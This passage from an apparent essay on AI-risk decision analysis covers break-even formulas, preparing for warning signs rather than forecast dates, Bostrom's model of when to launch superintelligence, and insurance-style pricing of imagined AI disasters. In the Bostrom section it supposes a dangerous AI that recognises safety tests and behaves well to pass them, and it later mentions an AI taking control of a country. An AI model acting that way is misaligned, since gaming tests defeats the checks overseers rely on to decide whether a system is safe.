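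With an L this large, the break-even formula justifies almost any sacrifice. A measure that lowers q by one in a million would save 50 million lives on average even if p were only 5%. If L is infinite, the formula stops working, because a measure that barely lowers q has the same infinite expected benefit as one that lowers it a lot. The critic is therefore right that the calculation of expected loss can be made to give any answer when nothing limits L, but wrong to say the same about R.

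A huge L also magnifies mistakes about whether a measure helps or harms. If a policy is as likely to raise q by one in a million as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero. But with a huge L, a slight change in either estimate makes the policy seem hugely beneficial or disastrous. People who disagree about AI regulation mostly disagree about whether it would raise or lower q, and multiplying by a larger L does not help them resolve that.

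Analysts can limit the problem by counting only people alive now, capping how bad any outcome can be, or ignoring probabilities below some very small threshold. Each method is controversial, since it can be hard to explain why a future person's life should count for nothing, or why a risk just below the threshold should not matter when one just above it does. Comparing measures that all reduce the same risk avoids the problem, because L cancels out, but the comparison cannot show how much to spend in total.

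### Waiting for signs instead of dates

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stop asking when AGI will arrive and to prepare for a range of possibilities. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, arrives in 2050, or comes from technology quite unlike today's. Their examples are technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where countries can coordinate.

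They separate these from policies that make sense only if AGI arrives at a certain time, such as strict safety requirements that take effect soon, and suggest that different policies should respond to different signs:

- Security rules should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it.
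- Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.
- Help for workers can respond to measured job losses, although governments need to set up the programmes years in advance.

Waiting for signs of AGI can make p less important. The measure that costs 3.5 is never worth buying if a government has to buy it now. But its benefit is 5 if AGI arrives, so if the government can wait until AGI has been built, the measure is worth buying then, whatever p was. In that case, p matters only for deciding whether to pay for preparations. If they cost 0.2, they are worth paying for when p is above 13%, or above 27% if the government would notice AGI in time in only half of cases.

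A lot therefore depends on whether anyone would notice in time. Sarma and colleagues name two signs that should make planners reconsider: AI systems that can finish software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying an automatic response to such signs. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The warning is sensible, but it weakens the plan, because a government that hasn't committed to a response in advance may keep deliberating after the sign appears instead of acting.

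Policies meant to work in every scenario also depend on dates more than they seem to, because training experts and building a testing agency take years. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations would not be finished in time if the shortest forecasts are right, and recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly. So a government with limited money still needs some estimate of p for the next few years to decide how much to spend on quick, crude measures and how much on slow, thorough ones.

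They also consider both the harm of preparing too little and the harm of preparing too much. Failing to prepare could be disastrous, and the effects would be obvious. The harm from preparing too much is easy to miss. For example, it can lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and those rules can prevent research. If people can point to a possible catastrophe without counting these harms, they can defend any amount of spending on safety.

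### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, and considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, it could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if:

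(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, a modest gain by Bostrom's standards, the limit would be 33%. That is still a much higher risk than most people would tolerate.

Bostrom spends most of the paper on how long to wait before launching, rather than on whether to launch now or never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day while they wait. With 40 years of life left on average, roughly 2.5% of people die each year. If x is 20%, a year's delay therefore has to reduce it by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. If a year's delay reduces x by one point, as McAleese guesses, waiting is worthwhile only if x is above roughly 60%.

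Bostrom's fuller models have the same structure, and their advice shifts with the inputs:

- If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years.
- Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but still worth having.
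- People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better, in which case impatience can favour an earlier launch.
- People who would not gamble their remaining years on a chance of many more should also wait longer.
- Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to those who are worst off favours an earlier launch.
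- If medicine were about to slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, a delay of 50 years could cost as few lives as one of less than ten years does now.

None of these results requires an estimate of p. Bostrom considers cases where AGI becomes possible in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years and works out the best pause for each. In many cases, the best pause lasts some months or a few years and comes after AGI has been built, when he expects safety research to go fastest. A government or company could adopt that plan today without knowing when AGI will become possible.

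Bostrom also shows how people might learn the missing value of x later. In one model, the people in charge start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. They then test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. A single pass would lower the average to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%, even before any further safety work. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. But this works only if dangerous systems tend to fail. A dangerous AI that recognised the tests and behaved well because of it would pass, and people would launch it sooner.

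The conclusions depend heavily on leaving out future generations. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said he had originally planned a second analysis from the point of view of reducing existential risk. If L includes everyone who might ever live, the deaths during a few years of delay are a small loss by comparison, and even a slight improvement in safety could justify a long wait. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch, depending on whether they count future generations.

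Bostrom does not offer the paper as a policy recommendation either. A pause might come so early that people lose patience before it is needed. It might also drive the work into secret military programmes, or require a system of control strong enough to be dangerous itself. Any of these could make d negative.

### Pricing imagined disasters

Whatever rule people use, they need to estimate how bad particular disasters would be and how well particular safeguards would work. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make such estimates for disasters that have never happened. They think AI presents a harder problem than the one Knight described. Knight's manufacturer could at least list what might happen to her factory, but many of the ways AI could cause harm may not have occurred to anybody.

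They take as their model an exercise that the American government already requires of insurers. In 2024 it asked them to imagine that a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but the description was detailed enough for them to estimate their losses from the buildings and businesses they insured.

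Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed stories of AI disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would be repeated regularly. Separating the groups matters because people who invent a vivid story may overestimate its probability. The detail also helps the underwriters, because a story that explains each step shows where somebody could have prevented the disaster.

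In their simplest model, disasters strike at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. For example, a type of cyberattack that happens once in 200 years on average and costs $400 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. An analyst who relied only on past events would put the cost at zero until the first attack. According to Carpenter and colleagues, repeating the exercise helps people imagine disasters they hadn't imagined before, and so gives better estimates than history alone, under reasonable assumptions about what the exercise costs.

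This could make estimates of d and L less arbitrary for disasters of limited size, where a break-even calculation can use them directly. It is less promising for existential catastrophe. Underwriters could estimate the damage in Atlanta because they knew what the buildings were worth and had seen other explosions. They have no comparable knowledge of how an AI might take control of a country, so their probabilities for that would be guesses like everyone else's. Insurers also learn from losing money when they set a price too low, but they would never have to pay a claim for human extinction.
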